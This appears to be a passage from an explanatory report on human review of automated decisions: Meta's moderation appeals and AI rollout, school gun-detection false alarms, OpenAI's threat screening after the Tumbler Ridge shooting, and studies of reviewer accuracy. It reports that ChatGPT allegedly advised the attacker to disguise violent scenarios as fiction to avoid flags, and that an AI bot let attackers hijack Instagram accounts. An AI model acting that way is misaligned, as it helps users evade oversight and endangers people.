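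Appeals succeeded much more often for nudity, where software made nearly all the removals, than for violence and incitement, where people made most of them. Classifier errors may be part of the reason. But spam removals were even more automated, and only 27 percent of appeals against them succeeded. Reviewers may also find it easier to see that a photograph contains no nudity than to overrule a colleague's reading of a threat.

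### Appeals as a fallback

Appeals correct only some wrongful removals. Meta restored 786,000 posts in the EU after appeals in those six months. It later estimated that about one removal in ten worldwide was wrong. If that rate applied to the 23.8 million removals in the table, about 2.4 million would have been mistakes, and appeals would have corrected about a third. This comparison is rough because the error rate and the removal count cover different places and periods.

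The 35 percent success rate probably overstates how often Meta is wrong, because users who think they have broken a rule are presumably less likely to appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users of all platforms in the EU had appealed against 165 million decisions since the law took effect, and that the platforms had reversed 30 percent of them. That figure probably overstates the platforms' error rate for the same reason.

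Appeals can also reveal missed cases if the person who reported a post can appeal Meta's decision to leave it up. Facebook received 1.9 million of these appeals about ordinary posts and removed about 190,000 posts as a result, less than 1 percent of all removals.

The stakes are higher when Meta closes an account, because the user loses access to everything on Facebook. Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU in the same period, 97 percent of them automatically. Nearly all the closures were for breaking its account integrity rules, which cover problems such as fake accounts. Users appealed 3.8 million times and got 862,000 accounts back. That is less than 1 percent of the closures, but it still means a great many people or businesses lost an account for a time.

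### What EU law requires

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. This requirement covers only complaints, so software can still make the first decision alone.

The word "supervision" is somewhat open to interpretation. A platform clearly complies if a trained person reads and decides each appeal. It is less clear whether a platform complies if a language model drafts thousands of decisions and an employee checks a few. Having an employee approve every draft without reading the posts would serve the rule's purpose even less.

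Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide appeals on Facebook and Instagram, and 9.2 hours to decide notices that a post is illegal, all of which people review. The difference doesn't prove that software decides most appeals, because legal questions are harder. Meta's report does not include the share of appeals that people decided, which a regulator would most need to judge whether human involvement is real.

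Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. These bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025 and ruled against it in 295, or 60 percent. Meta implemented only 32 percent of the decisions.

These rulings are poor evidence of Meta's overall error rate, partly because there are so few and partly because some were made without the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of its early decisions, but it also ruled for the user when a platform did not send the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes this as a continuing problem, especially for suspended accounts, where platforms rarely provide the content.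 A decision to restore an account without that evidence does not show whether the platform was right to suspend it.

### Error rates by language

The law also requires platforms to report indicators of their software's accuracy. Meta uses the automation overturn rate, the share of automatic actions that it later reverses. It warns that not every reversal corrects an error and that some errors are never reversed. For each language, the table shows this rate for ordinary Facebook posts and the number of people who review EU content on Facebook and Instagram.

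| Language | Automatic actions later reversed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 3 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

The overall rate across Facebook and Instagram was 4.1 percent. This is lower than the rate for any single EU language, so the total must include a lot of material that the language figures leave out. The 4.1 percent figure would be badly misleading for a user who writes in Italian.

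Maltese has the highest overturn rate in the table, but Slovenian, Irish and Estonian have some of the lowest, so the table doesn't show that software generally does worse in smaller languages. Low rates may not mean that the software makes few mistakes, though. If few Estonian speakers appeal, or nobody on the appeals team reads Estonian well, mistakes will go uncorrected and the rate will stay low. The rate also omits violations the software missed, which may be the bigger problem in a language with little training data.

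### Fewer removals in 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme and began focusing its automatic searches on illegal content and the most severe violations. Mistaken removals then fell by half, but total removals in categories such as hateful content and bullying also fell by as much as half, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

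A company can halve its mistaken removals by removing half as many posts, without getting any better at judging them. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. If it then removes only 500 and 50 are wrong, one removal in ten is still wrong, and it has left up about 450 posts that it would previously have removed correctly.

Meta replies that users did not see much more harmful content. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of the content people viewed to 0.07–0.08 percent, according to TechRound, and most other categories barely changed. This measure, called prevalence, is based on views, so leaving up thousands of posts that hardly anyone sees has almost no effect on it, even if the posts distress the few people they target.

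The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, claimed in June 2026 that threats against American lawmakers had risen sharply after Meta relaxed its moderation. Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. The timing of the rise is weak evidence that Meta caused it, since political violence was increasing for other reasons. Meta's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because a company that narrows its definition of hateful conduct can report no increase while hostility grows.

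Meta also started using language models to remove posts from the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts were harmless. This saves reviewers time, but the models miss some violations. In the running example, a classifier sends reviewers 108,000 posts a day, including 9,000 real violations, and misses another 1,000. If a language model cleared 80,000 of those posts and was right about 99 percent of them, reviewers would have 28,000 left to read, but the number of missed violations would rise from 1,000 to 1,800.

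### The plan of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years. Meta (2026) says the systems will take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and moderation in areas where offenders keep changing their methods, like drug sales and scams. The company will rely less on outside vendors. These vendors have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

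People will continue to design and evaluate the systems and make the decisions with the most serious consequences. Meta's examples are appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

This division of labour depends more on how much harm an error would do than on how uncertain the classifier is. Wrongly closing an account harms the user far more than wrongly deleting a comment, so by Chow's rule a closure justifies human review even when the classifier is quite confident. However, Meta's examples leave out most appeals about single posts, where users contest the meaning of what they wrote.

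The same announcement introduced an AI assistant that can reset passwords, explain removals and guide users through an appeal. This is useful to people who would otherwise wait days for help, but the assistant needs its own fallback. In *The Pulse*, Gergely describes a fault on Instagram that let anyone take over an account by asking an AI bot to replace the owner's email address. Hackers broke into about 20,000 accounts, apparently in the same episode (Social Media Today, 2026).

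### What the test results leave out

In early tests, Meta's new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent. They also found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught, and user reports of accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80 percent.

By June Meta was reporting a smaller average improvement. It said its language models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10 percent more real violations. If reviewers get 10 percent of decisions wrong, a 13 percent reduction would give the models an error rate of 8.7 percent. The smaller average suggests that solicitation was an unusually favourable case, although Meta may not have measured mistakes the same way both times.

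Infobae points out that these internal tests were not independently verified, and that the published accounts do not include the method, the definition of a mistake or the languages covered. Any of these details could change how the result should be interpreted.

Moderation can become more accurate on average while becoming less accurate in some languages. Suppose the models make 30 percent fewer mistakes than people in languages that account for four-fifths of posts and 55 percent more in the rest, and that people are equally accurate in both groups. Overall, the models make 13 percent fewer mistakes (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1.55 = 0.87). Meta could truthfully report that improvement even though moderation had become much worse for every user in the second group. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas the earlier ones covered about 80 languages,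 but these figures don't measure accuracy in each language.

The test's labels matter as much. Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). If the models copied those reviewers' mistakes and the people who labelled the test made the same ones, the test would have counted them as correct.

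Meta announced in March that it also plans to use AI to measure prevalence. Until now, people have labelled the samples used to find what enforcement missed. If similar models do both jobs, they may miss the same coded insult, and the official figures would then show no problem. Meta could guard against this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's answer.

### How quickly Meta is replacing reviewers

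In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first figure to 2025, whereas heise online and Social Media Today give it as the 2026 figure. Social Media Today also applies the 90 percent target to most content and advertisements, a much broader scope than the other two report.

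How fast the change looks depends on when Meta reached 50 percent. If it did so during 2025, it had already automated half of the work before it announced the plan in March. Either way, going from 50 to 90 percent automated cuts the human share from 50 to 10 percent, so a team needs only a fifth as many reviewers if the volume and time per case stay the same. The remaining cases will probably take longer, though.

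The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says it wants better moderation. An insider complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the rollout was too fast for the oversight in place. Employees also said that Meta lacked adequate performance measures, which Meta denied.

At the same time, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had used for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model may not hold for another, just as two versions of the same mammography program gave different scores. A company that replaces both its reviewers and its model within a few months will find it hard to tell which change caused a rise in complaints. The Postal Service, by contrast, took about 15 years to close most of its encoding centres and could watch the workload fall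 before closing them.

### What employees and campaigners report

In November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who said that job cuts had left "skeleton teams" in moderation. Știrile ProTV's summary, *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, says some teams lost half or two-thirds of their staff, whereas Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams kept two-thirds or half. One employee tried to raise a problem with several teams and found that they no longer existed.

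The employees said that the AI systems often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rules. Users then found it harder to reach a person who could help, even if they knew somebody at the company. Meta was letting go of contractors and also full-time employees who handled complicated cases. If that is right, the cuts included people who were supposed to make the difficult decisions under the March plan.

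Meta said that claims of political bias in enforcement were baseless, repeated its 13 and 10 percent figures and noted that users can appeal. The employees were anonymous and could see only parts of the system, so their accounts cannot show that mistakes have become more common overall. But Meta's reply doesn't answer the complaint about appeals, because mistakes can become harder to correct even if a model makes fewer of them than a reviewer.

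The best-known outside count of account removals and severe restrictions comes from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship of organisations concerned with gender, health and justice. It recorded 81 in 2024 and 210 in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations' accounts*. It recorded 657 in the first half of 2026.

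Sources disagree about the last figure. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) attributes all 657 incidents to Meta's platforms, while Infobae reports 657 incidents in 44 countries, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. Even at 514, the monthly rate was about five times that of 2025.

Some of the increase may come from the group becoming better known, so more people send it their cases. An incident is also not necessarily a mistake. Several incidents involved supporters of Brazil's president before an election, and Meta said most of its account removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules. The count also does not show that AI made the decisions. The data are more informative about appeals. Among 296 cases in which the user was known to have appealed, only 98 had a documented answer, and it is not known whether a person wrote any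 of those answers.

### The case for automation

Users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, far too many for people to check them all. If the total were 200 billion a quarter and each reviewer made 300 decisions a shift, Meta would need more than seven million reviewers at work every day. In practice, Meta can only choose which classifiers to use and how to use a limited number of reviewers.

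Speed also matters because a post does most of its harm while it is spreading. A model can judge a live threat or a scam in seconds, while a reviewer may not reach it for hours. The same speed also makes mistakes spread faster, as the employees complained. Meta can reduce this risk by having software act immediately on scams but wait for a reviewer before acting on political speech.

Consistency is a less convincing argument for automated moderation. A model that applies the same rule to everyone treats users more evenly than thousands of reviewers with different habits, but it also repeats the same mistake whenever a group uses a word in an unusual way. When reviewers disagree, an appeal has a reasonable chance of reaching someone who sees the post differently. That chance mostly disappears if the same model decides both the first case and the appeal.

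The strongest reason to automate moderation may be the harm the work does to moderators. Former moderators employed through outside firms in Kenya have taken legal action and described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental illness. They were paid as little as $1.50 an hour to watch extremely violent and explicit material. Their accounts show that the harm can be severe, but not how common it is. Meta says its contracts require vendors to provide psychological support, including individual counselling and a 24-hour service.

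Automating repetitive reviews of graphic content should reduce this exposure but won't end it, because people still have to label training examples and check samples afterwards. A smaller team may also see a higher proportion of disturbing cases. Better pay, counselling and limits on exposure would help the remaining reviewers. Exposure gives little reason to automate appeals about satire or political slogans, which seldom require anyone to watch violence.

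### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, welcomed parts of the March plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, thought the models could reduce wrongful removals, spare reviewers from the worst material and improve moderation in neglected languages. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. The 13 and 10 percent averages that Meta has since released do not meet that request.

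After its first review of how Meta disables accounts, the Board recommended on 4 June 2026 that Meta explain its reasons more clearly and make appeals more effective, with human review in difficult cases. Clearer explanations would help reviewers as well as users, because a user who knows which post caused the penalty can supply the missing context.

Human review of these appeals would be affordable. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 3.8 million appeals against closed Facebook accounts in the EU, Meta would need about 150 full-time employees for the work. At ten minutes each, it would need about 750. Meta counted roughly 40,000 people in safety and security in 2025. Recruiting reviewers for every language would be harder, since Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish.

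## Alarms about possible violence in schools and chatbot conversations

Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake, but no one can undo an armed police response to a false alarm or a shooting that a warning might have prevented. Schools and chatbot companies use human review as a fallback to look for threats that are very rare and sometimes only seconds away. A correct review helps only if the right person learns the result in time and acts on it.

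### From a camera to the police

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells gun-detection software that runs on a school's existing security cameras. Its chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and sends a picture, a short video and the camera's location to a person, who decides whether the threat is real. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* also reports Fraser's claim that an emergency response usually begins within 20 seconds.

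In Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers work for the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) explains that they either validate an alert and notify the county police, or cancel it, after which nobody should take further action. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, employs its own reviewers, who have military or police experience and check images before an alert goes out, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

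Maryland's inspector general for education found that Baltimore County's system scanned 9,500 cameras and had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, according to The Baltimore Banner. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts required a call to the police. A system with such low precision doesn't necessarily need a large review team, since even 5,000 alerts over two years would average only seven a day. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder than staffing the team when they cancel more than 99 of every 100 alerts.

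### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

According to the district's published timeline, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with teammates at Kenwood High School on the evening of 20 October 2025 and holding a bag of crisps.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
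| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen described about eight police cars and officers pointing guns at him. The officers handcuffed him before they found out what he had been holding.

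The reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes, but the handover failed. The alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal was one of several people who received alerts only for information, but someone who gets a text message with a link to a video of an apparent gun is likely to do more than take note of it.

The principal opened the link on a phone and paused the video to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that a person zooming in like this could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the message only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

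The district could prevent this mistake by sending alerts to principals only after a reviewer has validated them. In a real emergency, principals would then receive the alert a minute or two later. The change would also remove a safeguard, because nobody at the school could object if a reviewer cancelled an alert about a real gun. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts. He also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format.

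It might also have helped if the police precinct had called the district's safety office to ask what the reviewers had decided, but the timeline includes no such call. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the county police, yet officers from the same department set out at least 11 minutes later.

Training was another weakness. The district told the inspector general that it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance logs, so he could not confirm this. It retrained administrators and its police partners in November.

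Omnilert said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general instead attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. He found no racial bias, because the software does not consider a person's race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believed that bias played a part and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding doesn't fully resolve his concern, because software that does not use race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and a person decided to report the alert.

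### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The company's reviewers passed the image on as showing a possible gun. News reports based on the police report give the order of events but not their times.

The alert described a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown, and police arrived within minutes. An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on a closer look, the weapon might be a band instrument. The officer found the person from the alert, a student wearing a military costume for a Christmas dress-up day, among the children hiding in the band room.

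The human review failed if the reviewer's job was to tell guns from other objects. But Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said, "We don't think we made an error," and argued that school and police officials want an alert whenever there is "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent also said the system had worked as intended, according to WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025).

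Chow's rule gives some support to Alaimo's position, since missing a gunman would be far worse than briefly locking down a school. But this false alarm sent police into a building full of frightened children to look for somebody with a rifle. Amanda Klinger, of the Educator's School Safety Network, warned that false reports also cause "alarm fatigue", so people may react more slowly to the next alert.

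Reviewers also have strong reasons to confirm an alarm. Chad Marlow, who studies school security at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that reviewers will lean towards calling an object a weapon when a computer has flagged it as a gun and they know that seconds may matter. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a gun may contribute to a massacre, whereas ZeroEyes publicly defended the decision to forward an alarm triggered by a clarinet. These incentives mean that human review will remove fewer false alarms than the reviewers' ability to recognize guns would suggest.

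The dispatchers' second look could show how to improve the review, but accounts of it differ. The Washington Post reports that the dispatchers looked more closely at the flagged image. If so, the ZeroEyes reviewer could have noticed the instrument too, perhaps with a little more time. WKMG reports that they looked further at the school's security cameras, which suggests the reviewer may have needed more footage rather than more time with one picture.

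The principal's letter to families mentioned a student holding an instrument "as if it were a weapon" and asked parents to talk to their children about pretending to have a weapon, but it did not mention the costume. Kylee Ciullo, a parent, thought this omission made the alarm seem sillier than it was and led people to conclude that the system did not work.

### The shooting at Antioch High School

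The software raised no alarm when a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025. He killed a 16-year-old girl and injured at least one other student before killing himself. The shooting took place at 11:09 a.m., and the school's two police officers were elsewhere on campus and arrived after it had ended, according to Axios' *Two killed in shooting at Antioch High School, including the shooter* (2025).

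He had gone into a restroom just before the attack and posted photographs on social media. He then fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria, according to the Metro Nashville Police Department's *Antioch High School shooting case investigative update*.

The district, which had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's software, said the attacker was too far from the cameras. Omnilert gave a more detailed explanation in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. School officials had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it pointed at a different part of the room. The company also believes the attacker kept the gun hidden until he reached the cafeteria. The cafeteria camera later triggered an alert when police officers drew their guns.

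Omnilert has an interest in blaming camera placement. An injured student, Antonyous Henin, sued the company and a second firm, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026, according to WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. But under both explanations, no camera running the software had a usable view of the gun. The failure was in coverage, as it was with the payments that TD Bank left out of its monitoring.

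Better coverage might not have saved anyone at Antioch either. Even if the software had detected the gun as soon as the attacker entered, a response that began 20 seconds later would have started after the last shot. In Baltimore County, the human review alone took at least a minute.

Marlow told CNN that such systems have "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting, which seems too strong a claim to make about every kind of attack. Sean Braisted, a spokesman for the Nashville district, said the software would have improved the response to the 2023 shooting at the city's Covenant School, which killed six people, because it can detect an intruder who arrives with a visible weapon. Still, Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, said no data show that gun-detection software prevents school shootings.

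The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added scanners from Evolv Technologies that check students for weapons as they walk in. The scanners could find a gun hidden from a camera. However, the Federal Trade Commission had accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners detect all weapons, and the company settled the case.

### How OpenAI screens conversations

A chatbot conversation can reveal a plan months before an attack, so reviewers have more time than they do with a school camera. But they have less evidence to judge by, because many people who write about violence do not intend to commit it. OpenAI notes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that ChatGPT users ask about attacks in the news, express fear or anger, and discuss violence in fiction and history.

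OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company handles users who seem to be planning to harm others. OpenAI routes their conversations to a small team that is trained on its usage policies and can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

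The reviewers therefore decide separately whether to ban an account and whether to refer the user. A ban requires only that the user broke the company's rules, while a referral depends on what the user may do next. As a result, OpenAI bans some people it considers too dangerous to keep as customers without reporting them to anyone.

### How many innocent people a screen would flag

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and that 100 of them, or one in a million, are planning an attack. This base rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, not an estimate. A screen with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would flag 90 of the 100 and miss ten. It would also flag a tenth of the other 99,999,900 people. The number of innocent people flagged for each real threat is

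(0.10 × 99,999,900) ÷ 90 ≈ 111,000.

At five minutes each, the ten million reviews would take about 490 full-time employees a year. A small team can do the work only if the screen has a far lower false alarm rate. The right-hand column of the table shows a screen that wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. In both columns, reviewers recognise 90 percent of the real threats they see and wrongly refer 1 percent of the innocent people whose cases they review.

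| Out of 100 million people | 90 percent specificity | 99.99 percent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Innocent people flagged | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Innocent people flagged per real threat | 111,000 | 111 |
| Real threats referred to police | 81 | 81 |
| Innocent people referred to police | 100,000 | 100 |

Many people would accept 100 mistaken referrals to identify 81 attackers, but few would accept 100,000. The better result is optimistic, though, because sensitivity in the table stays at 90 percent despite the much higher specificity. If reviewers wrongly referred 10 percent of the innocent people they reviewed instead of 1 percent, they would send the police the names of 1,000 innocent people even with the better screen.

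### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, killed two relatives at home. The attacker then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, about how the company had handled the account. She said an automated system detected it in June 2025, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to involve the police. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time before it would refer a case to the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to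 B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed its staff had considered telling the police and decided against it.

People suing OpenAI describe a disagreement inside the company. According to Michigan Public (2026), one family's complaint alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports a similar allegation in the province's own lawsuit, that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, which the company's leaders refused. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm for the plaintiffs, says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

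These are allegations, and the two versions imply different fixes for OpenAI. If the plaintiffs are right, the classifier flagged the danger and the reviewers recognised it, but managers overruled them, so more reviewers or better training would not have helped. If OpenAI's version is complete, its staff applied the referral rule as written, and the rule was too strict. Either way, the classifier worked, and the company knew enough to ban the attacker's account.

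The attacker kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban also alerts a user that something in the conversation caused concern. In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker, on the second account, to avoid further flags by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* repeats this claim and notes that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

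### When to tell the police

British Columbia argues that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Nobody can know whether it would have. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, and officers might have visited the attacker and found no grounds to do anything more.

The better argument for a lower threshold is that a company sees only the conversation, while police may know about earlier complaints, threats to other people or access to guns. A message that seems vague to a company reviewer could alarm an officer who has been to the user's house before. OpenAI required evidence of an imminent attack, which it was unlikely to get from a chat.

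Edelson reports that OpenAI has defended a high threshold for referrals to police, partly by arguing that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Futurism asked how the company would locate users and raised the risk of swatting, in which someone makes threats in another person's name to send armed police to that person's home. People who expect to be reported may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, including those it might have persuaded to seek help.

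The province disputes the privacy defence in this case. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had the attacker's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy for Canada allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI's own terms therefore allowed it to report the attacker but did not require it to. This permission does not settle how many other users the company should report.

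The harm from a mistaken referral depends heavily on what the police do with it. They could start by checking their records or arranging to talk with the person's family, which would be far less dangerous than sending armed officers. To choose that response, they need to know how uncertain the warning is. At Kenwood High School, an alert that reviewers had already cancelled reached the first officer as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by sending the police a name and a frightening quotation without the rest of the conversation or the reviewers' doubts.

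### The new referral rule

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. She said that under these criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

This is weak evidence that the new rule works, because everybody at OpenAI already knew what had happened by the time the company reconsidered the case. O'Leary also gave no estimate of how many other accounts OpenAI would refer to the police under the rule. A better test would be to mix the old conversations with harmless ones and give them to reviewers who did not recognise the case.

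O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, so some or all of the changes may have come before the attack. If so, OpenAI might have found this account in time by applying the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned. An organisation that lowers its threshold should usually recheck cases that fell just short of the old one, as U.S. Bank had to do under its agreement with its regulator.

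OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. The B.C. government (2026) later complained that the company had made no meaningful effort to address the harm to those affected.

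Solomon's office said that by September OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had undertaken a review of past cases. The office said it was too early to call these steps sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing the company's practices.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the case shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). A legal duty to report would stop a company's managers from setting the threshold alone. It could also lead companies to report every doubtful case, as some banks do for fear of fines. Lawmakers would have to define the duty narrowly enough for the police to investigate the reports they received.

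## Experiments on people who review what a machine sends them

Experiments by psychologists and doctors suggest that reviewers' accuracy changes with the mix of cases they see and with what the machine shows them about each one. An organisation that plans a smaller review team usually assumes that the remaining reviewers will be as accurate as the old team, and these experiments tested parts of that assumption.

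### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. They also decided much faster that a picture had no tool when tools were rare, which suggests that they stopped searching too soon.

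Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport security officers. Mind wandering may be the main cause, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* after comparing searches by 60 people for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time.

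A classifier can reduce the problem by making real positives more common in the queue. Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of violations when they read everything, and 93 percent when half the cases they see are violations, as in the tool experiment. If a classifier flags 90 percent of violations and half its flags are correct, the classifier and reviewers together catch 83.7 percent (0.90 × 0.93), which is more than full review catches. Fallback would catch fewer than full review if reviewers were equally sensitive in both systems. It does better here whenever reviewers catch more than 77.8 percent of the violations in the queue (70 ÷ 0.90).

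This benefit requires a much better classifier than the one in the running example, where only 8.3 percent of flagged cases are real. When 10 percent or fewer of cases are real, untrained people can still miss 40 percent or more of their targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. For half the flagged cases to be real, the classifier could raise only 9,000 false alarms a day, a specificity of about 99.1 percent. Those false alarms would also tend to look like violations, so reviewers might not reach 93 percent.

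Filtering also does little to help reviewers catch a rare kind of violation in a queue full of common ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A moderator who sees hundreds of scams a day may therefore overlook a rare coded threat, even though most of the queue breaks the rules. A separate queue for rare and serious violations could help.

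### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results.

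A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The right-hand columns of the table show how often they rated a scan unremarkable when the AI had flagged something harmless.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
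|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

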